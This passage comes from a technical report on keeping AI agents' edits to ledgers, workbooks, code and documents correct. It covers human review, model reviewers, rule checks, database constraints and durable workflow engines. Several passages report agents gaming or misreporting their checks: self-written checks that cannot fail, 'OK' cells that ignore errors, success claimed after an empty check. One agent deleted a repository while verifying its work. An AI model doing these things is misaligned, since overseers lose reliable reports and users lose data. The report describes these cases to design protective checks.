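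Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. But independent studies also find that people often approve actions carelessly. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some type of action without a close look. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do this, even after adjusting for how much they used agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 percent of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. Among the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three did, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts.

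Carelessness is only part of the problem. A permission prompt shows a command before it runs, so even a careful user may not be able to tell what it will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Staging helps because the system can run the script on a private copy and show the user which files it changed.

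### Large changes and late files

Code reviewers usually work on a pull request, a set of changes proposed for the shared code. According to Google's engineering guide, as quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), 100 lines is a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large. The average task in SpreadsheetBench 2 changes 594 cells, which is a lot to check one by one.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by 60 percent. They also cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64 percent more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

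The effect on the finished software was much smaller. Of the files listed first, 56.7 percent were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth. The rate was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for very small ones, perhaps because reviewers had too little context. Files with more review comments were no less likely to need a fix later. So a short diff gets more attention per file, but that doesn't reliably lead to fewer bugs.

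### Reviewing what an AI has written

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested how people review AI edits to documents. Students in a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight suggested revisions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed, such as one that recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison, 129 students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and half also had to write a reason each time.

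Students who didn't have to give a written reason accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions. Those who did accepted 41 percent, and they accepted sound suggestions about as often (86 percent, compared with 81). Requiring a written reason is therefore one of the few measures shown to improve review without making people reject everything. It also slows reviewers down and loses its effect over time. Some students gave "Not really necessary" as the reason for every rejection. Accepting 41 percent of bad advice is still a high rate, though this was a class exercise, and people with a contract or a budget at stake may do better.

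Warnings seem to help less. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a notice before choosing between versions of a paragraph. Even those warned about distortions that writers tend to object to, such as more extreme political opinions, kept endorsing the AI's text. Users of the writing tool in *TreeWriter* (2026) liked its highlighted changes, but many said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely, despite a confirmation dialog.

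Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

### Models as reviewers

Models can review changes without tiring after 50 prompts, and they have become fairly good at finding bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a known bug. The agents weren't told that there was a bug. Human reviewers had originally caught about half of the bugs, and people discovered the rest only after the merge.

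Claude Opus 5 did best, identifying the bug among its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, five months older, managed 47.7 percent. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, at a cost of about three dollars and ten minutes per review. Adding the human reviewers' catches brings the total to 82.1 percent. (The human share is half only because of how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how good people are.)

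Models have some of the same weaknesses as human reviewers. They did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on 800 tasks from two private company repositories, where performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Reviewers could see the bug from the changed lines alone in 22.8 percent of those private tasks, half the rate in the open-source projects. The rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

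The benchmark counts missed bugs but not false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measured both by having six models judge whether programs met their requirements. The models accepted about 1 percent of the faulty programs and rejected 10.6 percent of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 16 percent of the correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models tend to reject good code. Newer models seem to do this less. Those in the later study rejected correct programs about a third as often as the models in the work it replicated.

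When bad edits are rare, a false alarm rate of 10 percent can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits and 20 are bad. At the rates above, the reviewing model would flag all 20 but also about 104 good ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), which studied developers' reactions to the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit, found a lower but still considerable share, counting 35.8 percent of the issues CodeRabbit raised as false positives. People who get many false alarms may start approving flagged edits by habit too.

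Evidence on documents is thinner. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in two small batches but only 4 of 144 in six larger ones, where it also reported errors that were not there, including a "telepathic squirrel". The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, so Parekh and colleagues can't tell whether it was overloaded or failed to load the papers. A loading failure seems more likely, because one of the small batches had seven papers, almost as many as the eight in each larger batch. In either case, they sensibly recommend that a program check that the quoted text occurs in the document before anyone acts on a reported error.

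### Smaller edits: PatchWrite

An agent that regenerates a whole section to fix one citation gives the reviewer a whole section to check. Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, limits each edit to one block of at most 40 lines in a LaTeX paper:

1. The model sees the paper with numbered lines and names the lines it wants to replace, along with the new text.
2. The software applies the edit to a candidate copy and compiles it. It searches the compiler's log for serious errors, because the compiler can produce a PDF even when something has gone wrong.
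3. It checks that every citation is known and that every reported number appears in the experiment's log.
4. If everything passes, the candidate replaces the paper. Otherwise the last good version stays.

In the main test, Yang put eight kinds of fault into 24 short papers, making 192 cases. In every case, PatchWrite preserved an unrelated sentence about a model's "12 layers", while rewriting the section changed the number to 16. But Yang had scripted both repairs, including the unwanted change, so the test only demonstrates the mechanism.

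In a second test, the model Qwen3.7-plus proposed the edits. The software accepted 75 percent of them. All the failures came from two kinds of fault where the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into comments instead, the software accepted every edit, though only 84.9 percent met a strict test of whether the fault was gone. When PatchWrite rejects an edit, it rewrites the section instead, which brings back the original risk, so it would be safer to stop and ask for guidance.

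Someone should still read the short diff, because a bad edit can pass both checks. In one accepted edit, the model replaced an invented citation with a real one from the paper's own bibliography, but it was the source for a different claim.

### Grouping changes and showing what they mean

When a job needs hundreds of changes, it helps to group them by purpose. For the expense correction, one group could contain the two ledger balances and the report cells that depend on them. If a hidden sheet had become visible, that change would fit no requested purpose and would appear by itself, where a reviewer is more likely to question it. Rahman and colleagues recommend grouping related files but haven't yet tested whether this leads to fewer missed bugs. In their earlier survey, 66 percent of reviewers wanted either this grouping or an order they could customise.

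In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach with an Excel agent called PISTA. An early version highlighted every changed cell, which users found overwhelming. PISTA instead pauses after each meaningful step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it writes. In a study with 16 people, users noticed 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with an ordinary agent, and they explained PISTA's work in more detail. They completed about half the subtasks with either agent. One participant said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking feel less necessary.

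*Task-State Governance* describes TaskVM, a system that organises review around the result. When a user postpones a project briefing by a day, for example, TaskVM lists the values the user wants (the new date in the calendar and the team announcement), the facts to preserve (a flight booking) and what the applications currently show. A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots against the wanted values and the facts to preserve, so the agent can't declare its own work finished. The interface also marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and locks items that nobody can restore.

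TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 automated tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from the screen, but took 2.2 times as long. TaskVM's agent and verifier were the same model with separate instructions, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

In one study, 37 people supervised recorded runs with TaskVM and with a chat window. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat window, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM and two with the chat window. But participants' corrections were no more accurate with TaskVM, as 18 of 35 scored cases were right with each interface.

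### What is worth a person's attention

The best argument for human review is that only the user knows what they meant. The budget holder, for example, can tell at a glance that the laptop belongs under Equipment. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested model reviewers on code that was wrong only because it broke a convention of its field, such as code that divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the contract required the actual number. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the convention. A written specification would settle such cases, but users seldom write down everything they take for granted.

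However, the approval figures show that people stop checking requests when they keep coming. A person who approves 60 commands in an afternoon provides little protection, and may be worse than having no reviewer if the company has dropped other checks because "a human approves everything".

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of review. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The difference suggests that people pay attention when the question is about what they want, although a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. It seems best to leave routine commands to automatic checks and ask the person about the plan, the finished result and anything irreversible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

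For the expense sheet, the user would see one question at the end: "The budget has gone from 230 euros overspent to 50 euros left. Is that what you wanted?" Most people would say no, including many who would have approved the formula.

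## Which rules can be checked automatically before a change is kept?

Automatic checks can take over much of the routine reviewing that people do badly. A program can compare every cell of a workbook within seconds, and it applies a rule the same way to every edit. But it can only apply rules that somebody has declared, as with a database's constraints.

### State, transition and frame checks

Let s be the state of an artifact before an edit and s′ its state afterwards. A state check looks only at the result:

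I(s′) must be true.

In double-entry bookkeeping, accountants record every amount twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so the total debits in s′ must equal the total credits. If an agent records a hotel bill as a debit of 450 euros and a credit of 540, the check fails. Because a state check needs no record of the earlier state, it also finds damage that was there before the edit. Running it before the agent starts finds old errors that would otherwise block a good edit.

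A transition check compares the two states:

J(s, s′) must be true.

For example, once an accountant has closed February, no February entry may change. If an agent changes both sides of a February entry from 450 to 540, debits still equal credits, so a check must compare the new state with the earlier one to detect the change.

A frame condition is also a comparison, but it depends on the request. If T is the set of cells that the request allows the agent to change, then

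s′(x) = s(x) for every cell x outside T.

If the user asks for a correction to the hotel bill in cell B4, the agent should edit only B4. Totals that depend on B4 will change too, so a practical check compares the formulas of all other cells before and after the edit, along with the values of those that don't depend on B4. The closed-month rule is the same for every edit, but somebody has to work out which cells the agent may edit for each new request.

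Someone also has to decide what counts as equal. Wu and Wu define equality separately for each task, because saving a file can change its bytes without changing its content. A comparison that is too strict rejects harmless edits. Five of WorkBuddy's Word files failed their checks on content outside the target. The tester blamed renumbered style identifiers, which no reader would see, but Wu and Wu could not confirm that explanation.

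An agent that does nothing satisfies every frame condition. When Wu and Wu ran the unchanged files from their 50 hard tasks through the checker, the files scored 100 out of 100 for preservation and 0 for the requested changes. A complete set of checks therefore includes a target check, which tests whether the requested change was made.

### What a database can enforce

A database runs its declared rules inside the transaction, so an edit that breaks one can't commit. PostgreSQL offers these mechanisms, among others:

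| Mechanism | Example | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Column type | A balance is a number | State |
| Primary key | No two expenses have the same identifier | State |
| Foreign key | Every expense belongs to a category that exists | State |
| CHECK constraint | A balance is not negative | State, within one row |
| Trigger | A row from a closed month keeps its old values | Transition |
| Deferred trigger | Debits equal credits at commit | State, across many rows |
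| Row permissions | The agent's account can update only two rows | Frame |

A trigger can check a transition because PostgreSQL gives it both the old and the new version of the row. To protect February, the trigger raises an error if the row's month is in a list of closed months. It has to cover insertions and deletions as well as updates, or an agent could delete the February row and insert a different one.

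A deferred trigger can compare total debits and credits when a transaction commits. It adds up only the rows visible to its own transaction, so two concurrent transactions can each pass the check but together break the rule. This problem, called write skew, remains possible unless the database runs at its strictest isolation level, serializable.

No database has a general rule that everything outside the request must stay the same, because it has no information about the request. Row permissions come close if someone sets up a temporary account for the job. Alternatively, the agent can work on a branch, and a check can list the rows that differ from the live table and reject the merge if any are outside the request. With a system such as Git4Data, this comparison is fast enough not to cause delays.

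### Checks on a saved workbook

A spreadsheet allows almost any edit. Excel can restrict what a person types into a cell, but a program that writes the file directly bypasses the restriction. The checks therefore have to run outside the workbook, on the saved file.

Finance has well-established conventions to draw on. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, introduced MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build 101 financial workbooks from scratch. Finance experts wrote 129 criteria for judging them. The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, met the pass standard on only 16 percent of the tasks. Many criteria concern layout, but several would serve as checks on any edit:

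| Criterion | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| No formula errors | A cell shows #REF! because the agent deleted a cell it refers to |
| Subtotals tie to totals | A sum leaves out one line or counts it twice |
| A value agrees wherever it appears | Net income differs between two sheets |
| No constants inside formulas | `=B4*0.19` instead of a reference to the cell with the tax rate |
| References are anchored correctly | A formula copied down one row no longer points at the exchange rate |

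Anchoring errors are easy to miss. If A2 holds the exchange rate, `=A2*B2` copied one row down becomes `=A3*B3`, and if A3 is empty, Excel returns 0 rather than an error. Writing `$A$2` keeps the reference fixed.

Unlike a benchmark that judges new workbooks, a check on an edit can compare the result with the original file. It can require every cell that held a formula before the edit to hold one afterwards, unless otherwise requested. This rule would have caught the averaging formula that WorkBuddy replaced with a fixed number.

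An agent can pass the test for formula errors without fixing a broken calculation, because Excel's IFERROR function can replace the error with another value, such as 0. Poeltl and colleagues allow IFERROR only for errors that the spreadsheet model is supposed to produce, such as the error from looking up a month that has no data yet.

Agents often edit workbooks through openpyxl, a Python library that writes formulas without calculating them. Until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file, formula results may be missing or out of date. Some workbooks in MBABench-2.0 showed #NAME? errors only after recalculation. A sound check therefore saves the file, recalculates it in a spreadsheet program and reopens the saved version before comparing formulas and values.

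A workbook that recalculates without errors can still contain wrong values. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the recalculation script reported no errors, but the workbook had no formulas, so the check did not test the values. In another run, the agent read back the wrong row and accepted the result.

### Inserted, sorted and moved rows

Changes to a sheet's structure can break formulas that nobody has touched. In the expense sheet from the previous section, B6 contains `=SUM(B2:B5)`. If someone inserts a row for a keyboard directly below the last item, the formula moves to B7 but still adds only B2 to B5. The total is then too low, even though every formula is still valid.

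Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, measured how often people leave such errors behind. Twelve people worked in Google Sheets and 13 in Kale, a prototype spreadsheet. In Kale a formula can refer to a single cell, a whole row or a whole column, but not to an arbitrary block of cells. The table shows how many of those who could have run into each problem ended up with a wrong formula:

| Change to the sheet | Google Sheets | Kale |
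|---|---|---|
| New rows at both ends of a list of classes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| New column that an average should include | 10 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| New students at the end of a gradebook | 5 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting rows that a formula refers to | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting rows that contain named cells | 7 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| Moving the first or last row of a range | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Coblenz and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke these errors, so the rates don't measure how often they occur in everyday work. The results do suggest that people often overlook such errors. Four participants noticed that a sum left out new rows but repaired only one end of its range. No one using Google Sheets repaired the formula whose named cells had not moved during sorting.

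Kale made four of the six problems impossible, which is better than checking for them afterwards. But its users did not get significantly more formulas right overall, and few companies will switch to a prototype. In an ordinary workbook, the practical remedy is to have a separate program add up the rows and compare the result with the total. Agents need this check at least as much as people do, because openpyxl doesn't adjust formulas when it inserts a row.

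### Code and documents

Programming languages come with checks that spreadsheets lack. A parser rejects a file with a missing bracket. In compiled languages, the compiler also rejects a call to a function that no longer exists. For structured text such as a settings file, a schema can list the required fields and their types.

Tests go further because they run the program. Wu and Wu point out that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, uses two groups of tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must pass after the edit, and tests that passed before must still pass. The second group works as a frame condition on the program's behaviour, but it covers only behaviour that has a test.

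Documents need checks on structure as well as appearance. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. If an agent types a bullet character in front of each line, the page looks like a bulleted list, but Word doesn't treat it as one and won't continue it when the user adds an item. The checker reads the list property from Word, so it rejects typed bullets.

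Each check also covers some things the edit should leave alone, such as the surrounding text, the number of paragraphs or the size of a table. Park and colleagues chose these separately for each type of edit and did not compare whole documents, so the checks would miss damage to anything else. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1 percent of the tasks, while three people averaged 82.8 percent. All eight agents did worse when a task combined several edits. For example, the score of ZCode with GLM-5.2 fell from 58.2 to 39.6 percent.

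### Five checks and three bad edits

Back to the ledger, where an agent has to move 1,200 euros from Travel to Equipment and update the report. The March balances are 8,000 for Travel, 5,000 for Equipment and 0 for Furniture. The same table holds February's balances, and the accountant has closed February. Five checks run before anything becomes final:

| Check | Kind | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
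| 1. No balance is negative | State | At every update, as a CHECK constraint |
| 2. The report and the ledger show the same balances | State | After recalculating a staged copy of the workbook |
| 3. The March balances add up to the same total as before | Transition | Just before commit |
| 4. February's balances are the same as before | Transition | At every update, as a trigger |
| 5. Only the March balances for Travel and Equipment, and the report cells that depend on them, have changed | Frame | Just before commit |

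(Check 3 suits a move between categories. A new expense is supposed to raise the total.)

Suppose the agent makes one of three mistakes. It types an extra zero and tries to move 12,000 euros, it moves the money to Furniture, or it swaps two digits and moves 2,100 euros.

| Bad edit | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 to Equipment | fails | not run | not run | not run | not run |
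| 1,200 to Furniture | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 2,100 to Equipment | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A database constraint rejects the first update because the extra zero would have taken Travel to −4,000. Without the constraint, the mistake would have passed the check on the total, since −4,000 and 17,000 still add up to 13,000.

With the money in Furniture, Travel is 6,800, Furniture is 1,200 and the total is 13,000. The agent copied these figures into the report, so the report matches the ledger. Only the frame condition fails, because the agent changed Furniture, which is not part of the request.

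The swapped digits leave Travel at 5,900 and Equipment at 7,100. The total is right, the report matches and nothing else has changed. A target check would catch this mistake by requiring Equipment to rise by exactly 1,200, provided the 1,200 comes from the user's request or the invoice. If the agent supplies the figure, the check will accept the 2,100. The check would also miss an error in the request itself.

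### Where the rules come from

People write most rules and make mistakes in them, so a check that has never rejected a bad file may be unable to reject anything. Poeltl and colleagues tested each of the 109 criteria that they left to a model with two workbooks, one that clearly met the criterion and one with a single planted violation. The same method works for fixed rules.

A program can also infer rules from past data by looking for conditions that have always held. If none of the last 100 hotel bills exceeds 500 euros, the program might propose 500 as a limit, which would block a legitimate bill of 540. Even if the bills were independent, 100 without an exception would be compatible with exceptions in about 3 percent of cases. A mistake that occurs often enough in the data can also become a rule. There seems to be little published evidence on how well such rules catch agents' errors, so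 for now it makes sense to use inferred rules as warnings until a person who knows the business has confirmed them.

Failures are another source of rules. *SheetCompass* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent with a store of fixed rules, hints and patterns from past failures. One fixed rule keeps a formula's own cell out of the range the formula reads, which prevents circular references.

Models can propose rules too. In RevGuard, contracts written by a model, which list text fragments to preserve, did about as well as contracts written by people. For spreadsheet rules, Lan and colleagues had a model compare a strong agent's runs with a weaker agent's runs on the same tasks, then rewrite the weaker agent's instructions to include the steps it had missed.

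An early version told the agent to recalculate the workbook after an edit. The agent complied and often stopped there, and the number of failed tasks in which it had skipped a proper check went up. In one task it only confirmed that the file existed. In another it ran a check that printed nothing and then reported success. The model therefore proposed a stricter rule:

1. Reopen the saved workbook twice, once to read the formulas and once to read the calculated values.
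2. Check the cells that the request names, the first and last edited rows and one row in between.
3. Check one row that should not have changed.
4. If anything is wrong, repair it and check again.

With the final instructions, GPT-4.1 mini completed 48.5 percent of 200 test tasks, up from 25.5 percent with the original instructions. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 39.5 to 51.5 percent. GPT-5.4, the strong agent, also rose, from 67.5 to as much as 81.3 percent, when it used instructions written for the weaker agents. The new instructions covered much more than checking, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the checks.

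Checking a single row that should not have changed is a weak test of a frame condition, the rule that an edit leaves everything else as it was. If an agent damages one row at random in a sheet of 1,000, the check has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A program can compare all 1,000 rows almost as quickly, and it won't skip the comparison.

### Why an agent should not control its own checks

When a check fails, an agent can make it pass by fixing the file or data, or by changing the check. Changing the check is often easier, and an agent may do it without intending to deceive, for instance because it mistakenly believes the check is wrong.

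Checks that agents write for themselves tend to be weak. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook in which GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years' values. It then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those values. An average always lies within that range, so the check could never fail.

A related fault turned up in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A cell on the summary sheet was supposed to show "OK" only if every check had passed. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, the formula counted the cells containing "FAIL" and showed "OK" if there were none. A broken check showed an error such as #VALUE!, which the formula did not count, so the summary cell still showed "OK".

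The rules should be stored where the agent can't edit them. In PostgreSQL, a table's owner can drop its constraints and disable its triggers, so the agent's account should not own the tables it works on. For code, the software can run the tests from a protected copy of the repository and ignore any changes the agent made to the tests. A script that checks a workbook should run outside the agent's workspace. The agent still needs to see why a check failed, or it can't repair the edit.

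Some rules turn out to be wrong. The original spreadsheet instructions in Lan and colleagues' experiment required formulas for every calculation. The model sensibly relaxed this rule, because some users explicitly ask for fixed values. A separate process proposed the change, rather than the agent doing the edits in the middle of a job. Lan and colleagues chose among the versions of the instructions by their results on 30 tasks set aside for the purpose. A company can revise its own rules the same way, and have a person approve any that it loosens.

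### Fixed rules and a model's judgment

Many useful criteria are too vague for a fixed rule. In MBABench-2.0, fixed rules check 20 of the 129 criteria, including whether the final answers are right. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear. Fixed rules cover so few criteria partly because every agent lays out its workbook differently. For a single company's workbook with a known layout, many more of these criteria could be fixed rules.

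Experts graded 12 of the workbooks by hand, and the model's verdicts matched theirs 96.4 percent of the time. The model missed 11.1 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 1.82 percent of the criteria that the workbook met. At that rate, a perfect workbook checked against 109 criteria would get about two false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, only about 14 percent of perfect workbooks would get none. This is why the benchmark lets a workbook pass with up to eight violations. Fixed rules can each be allowed to block a change, even in a long list, but doing the same with model judgments would block most good work.

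*SheetCompass* handles the uncertainty by letting its model answer "suspicious" as well as "pass" or "fail". The model bases its answer on statistics from before and after the edit and a summary of the changes. A "suspicious" result is a natural point to involve a person.

Sun and colleagues built the three signals mentioned earlier (execution errors, a model's reflection on its work and its confidence) into a system called ACID-Agent. The confidence signal estimates how well the evidence supports the agent's code. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, calculates a score for a piece of text with n tokens:

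confidence = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to token i. ACID-Agent scores the important pieces of code twice, once with the agent's findings about the data in its context and once without them. Suppose the agent selects the rows where the region is "North". If it has seen that value in the file, its findings should make the code much more probable. If the findings make little difference to any of the pieces, the agent may be guessing, so ACID-Agent discards the step and retries up to twice. The test could wrongly flag code that is obvious without any evidence.

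The 10.6 percent gain that Sun and colleagues report is in percentage points. On 104 data-analysis tasks with the Qwen3.5 model, ACID-Agent scored 74.6 percent and Claude Code 64.0. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gain was only 3.2 points, from 74.2 to 77.4. ACID-Agent also took more than twice as many coding steps as Claude Code. In a smaller comparison on one subject area, its score dropped from 90.0 to 78.3 percent when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and in the agent's memory. Rolling back failed steps therefore seems to account for a good part of the benefit. Sun and colleagues did not test the confidence score by itself, and their tasks only involved answering questions about data files, not editing a ledger.

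*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking work, using seven coding models, about 30 tasks from SWE-bench and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models. A cost of 1 means the same cost as with no added checking.

| How the checking works | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Relative cost, Terminal-Bench / SWE-bench |
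|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 / 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 / 0.85–0.89 |
| Agent rechecks its work at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76 / up to 1.56 when the software rejects the work |
| Separate critic at the end | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 / 1.00–1.04 |

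The critic was a cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, that started with a fresh context. It could run programs and report problems but was not allowed to change the work. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two points means little, but all four versions of the critic helped on both benchmarks.

The critic's most useful findings combined a model's judgment with a fixed test. In one task, the agent wrote a search pattern for a log file, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. Thinking of that case took judgment, but anyone could confirm the failure by running the pattern on that line. The agent repaired the pattern and passed.

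Agents seldom check their edits unprompted. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents made a recognisable check after only 6 to 14 percent of the turns in which they changed something, counting checks made before the next change or before the agent stopped. Some checks tested the wrong thing. DeepSeek V4 Flash confirmed that its faster database query gave the same output as the old one, but it missed the time limit, which was the task's main requirement.

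Checking can do damage. After being instructed to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the website. It tried to rebuild the setup but failed a task it had passed without the instruction. Kimi K2.7 Code ran a deployment test and left the test content on the live branches. A check that writes anything should therefore run on a disposable copy.

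## What do current agent frameworks and products guarantee?

Most people who use agents rely on whatever safeguards come with the product rather than building staging, compensation or rule checks themselves. Makers use words such as "checkpoint" and "rollback" for different things. Makers of workflow engines promise that a job will continue after a crash, while makers of coding agents promise to restore some of the files the agent has changed. Spreadsheet assistants depend mostly on the version history of Excel or Google Sheets, and none of these products can recall an e-mail once it has been sent.

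These products change often, so this section compares them as documented on specific dates in 2026: 6 June for Codex, 14 August for Gemini CLI, 24 August for Replit, 21 September for GitHub Copilot CLI, 22 September for Claude Code, 24 October for Restate and 15 November for Cursor.

### Durable execution

A workflow engine is a program that runs a job of many steps and records its progress. Restate, Temporal and DBOS are examples, and LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a similar feature. Their main guarantee is durable execution, which means that a job continues after a crash without repeating the steps it has completed. For the ledger job, it works like this:

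1. The engine gives the job an identifier and stores the instruction.
2. The model replies that it wants to subtract 1,200 euros from Travel. The engine stores the reply in a log.
3. The tool subtracts the money, and the engine stores the result.
4. The model replies that it wants to add 1,200 to Equipment. The engine stores this too, but then the machine crashes.
5. The engine starts the program again from the beginning, perhaps on another machine. Whenever the program reaches a step with a stored result, the engine supplies that result and doesn't run the step. Travel therefore stays at 6,800.
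6. The program reaches the first step without a stored result, which is the addition to Equipment, and runs it.

The engine has to store the model's replies as well as the tools' results, because a model that gets the same instruction twice may choose different steps the second time. The log would then no longer match the program.

LangGraph saves the agent's state after each step of a workflow. If a step contains three tool calls and the process crashes after the second, the whole step runs again, including the two calls that succeeded. Developers can avoid this by giving each call its own step.

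Even then, a small gap remains between a step's effect and its entry in the log. If the machine crashes after the database has subtracted the 1,200 but before the engine has stored the result, the engine runs the subtraction again. Frameworks such as LangGraph and Temporal leave this problem to the tools, which need idempotency keys to recognise a repeated request, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out. DBOS can close the gap in one common case, when a step changes only the PostgreSQL database that holds the DBOS log. The step can then commit the change and the log entry in one transaction. A step that sends an e-mail still has the gap, because the mail server is a separate system.

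### Progress without correctness

The log contains whatever happened, whether or not it was right. Durable execution therefore helps with some failures and does nothing about others:

| What goes wrong | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| The machine crashes between the two ledger updates | Continues with the second update |
| The mail server is down for ten minutes | Tries again later |
| The agent chooses the wrong category | Completes the job with the wrong category |
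| The agent stops early and reports success | Records the job as complete |
| A colleague changes the Travel balance while the machine is down | Supplies the old balance from the log |

If the agent misreads the invoice and decides to move 2,100 euros, the engine reuses that decision after a crash and completes the wrong correction. An agent that restarted from scratch would read the invoice again and might get it right.

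The last row is a stale read that durable execution can make worse. For example, an agent reads a Travel balance of 8,000 at ten o'clock, the machine crashes, and the job resumes at eleven. While it is down, a colleague books a train ticket for 300 euros. An agent that started again would read 8,300, but the engine supplies the stored 8,000. If the tool then writes a result calculated from that figure, the total omits the ticket. A version check at write time would prevent this, but the developer has to add it.

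### What the developer still has to write

A workflow engine can also run a saga, in which the job undoes its completed steps if a later one fails. Restate's *Rollback on Failures* shows how much of this the engine does. In the example, an agent books a trip:

1. The booking function starts with an empty list of undo actions.
2. When the model asks for a hotel, the hotel tool first adds "cancel the hotel" to the list and then makes the reservation.
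3. The flight tool does the same with "cancel the flight".
4. If a tool reports a terminal error, meaning one that another attempt won't fix, the function stops the agent and runs the undo actions in reverse order.
5. The function then passes the error on to whoever requested the trip.

Restate guarantees that the undo actions will run even if the machine crashes during the rollback. The program keeps the list of undo actions in ordinary memory, which a crash erases, but rebuilds it when it runs again from the beginning.

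The developer has to do everything else, which includes writing the cancellation code, deciding which errors are terminal, and making sure that every cancellation can safely run twice or when there is nothing to cancel. The hotel tool registers the cancellation before it books, so the list includes the hotel even if the booking succeeds and the reply gets lost. This is safer than undoing only the steps that reported success, but the function may try to cancel a reservation that was never made.

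Restate also has a version for the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The SDK normally returns a tool's error to the model as text, so that the model can try something else. In Restate's version, a terminal error ends the run and starts the rollback, so the model loses that chance. If no compact car is available, a model that receives the error might book a larger one, whereas the rollback cancels the hotel and the flight.

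More seriously, only an error starts the rollback. If the model books the hotel and then ends with a question about flight times, the function returns the question as a normal result and the hotel stays booked. It also stays booked if the model chose the wrong week. The example has no final check to prevent this. A developer would have to add one that raises an error if, for instance, either booking is missing or their dates don't match.

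The Agents SDK supports checks called guardrails, which are functions that inspect an input or output and can stop the run. The developer has to write the rules for a particular ledger.

### How a coding agent's checkpoint works

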